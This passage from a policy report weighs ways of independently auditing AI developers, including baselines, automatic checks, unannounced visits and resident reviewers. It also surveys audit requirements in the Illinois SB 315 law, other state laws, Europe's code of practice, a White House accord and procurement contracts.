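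Brown's company sells these audits, but his argument does not depend on that. In the example of the 99% rule, employees could approve every decision without reading it. The software would report perfect compliance, and running it for longer would not reveal the problem. Someone has to compare the measurement with what employees do.

Brown also cites a letter in which Australia's financial regulator, APRA, criticised banks, insurers and pension funds for relying on point-in-time checks and samples. APRA found that many of their audit and risk teams lacked the skills to assess AI. He argues that an organisation without the skills to audit an AI system also lacks the skills to design a program that monitors it.

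This objection is weaker for resident reviewers, because they can question a measurement whenever they see that it no longer makes sense. But they need a baseline too, such as a record of how long employees take to approve requests when the review begins.

The baseline needs repeating after each significant change to the system. If it takes three weeks, auditors work three weeks a year when there is one such change a year, and 36 weeks when there is one every month. The point-in-time audit is then nearly a full-time job, and Brown's position and that of Charnock and colleagues lead to much the same arrangement.

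### How to combine visits and checks

A developer that cannot host a permanent team can combine several kinds of scrutiny. Suppose two auditors spend four weeks on a baseline. One of them then spends half a day a week reviewing the results of automatic checks. Both return for a week after each of three major changes, and make two unannounced visits of two days each. This takes about 20 person-weeks a year, less than a tenth of the time six residents spend.

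The automatic checks can find a known problem within hours but will miss any that nobody thought to measure. Auditors can look for such problems by visiting after major changes. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing beforehand on what should trigger a visit, such as a large increase in a model's abilities, new permissions for agents, a change to the monitoring, or the failure of a safety control. If auditors automatically received a message whenever someone changed an agent's permissions, they would rely less on the developer to report such events. Some triggers, such as a serious incident, may come only after harm has occurred.

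Unannounced visits show how people work when they have not prepared for an audit. They are harder to arrange at an AI developer than at a restaurant, because visitors need vetting, equipment and supervision, and the company may have to pause a large training run. The auditors and the company could complete the vetting and prepare the laptops in advance, and keep only the date secret. Surprise adds little when the evidence is hard to change at short notice, such as a year of logs that the company cannot alter.

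The weakest arrangement is to let the developer decide each time whether it wants a review. Charnock and colleagues warn that the developer may invite reviewers when it expects good results and put them off when it does not.

Even a good combination leaves gaps that residents might fill. For example, employees may slowly learn to ignore an alert without triggering a visit, and if auditors do come, the employees may start responding again while they are there. A developer could keep two residents instead of six and call in specialists when needed. The two residents would work 92 person-weeks a year.

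### What current rules require

Illinois is the first American state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois largely modelled its law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but neither requires yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

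The Illinois law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from their internal use of AI, and to update it every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law also sets requirements for access, reporting, keeping records and publishing audit results.

A developer could probably meet the audit requirement with one short audit a year. A compliance audit can show that a developer ignored its own plan, but it may miss a danger that isn't in the plan, such as a supplier's test environment with an open internet connection. Still, the law may matter well beyond Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have effectively set a national standard, because developers will offer their systems in all of them.

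Charnock and colleagues note that developers who sign Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations.

The White House accord, in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, is voluntary. CNBC reports that it is one page long and that President Trump called it "morally binding". The signing did not settle who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to, so a one-week test might satisfy the accord just as well as a permanent team.

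Customers can demand more than the law requires. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audit requirements when they buy AI systems, with particularly strong ones for health and defence. A hospital could use its contract for a diagnostic tool to secure complete logs, notice of every new version and the right to bring its auditors back after a change. For a vendor that already keeps logs, these terms would cost little, and they would let a short audit find failures that began months earlier.
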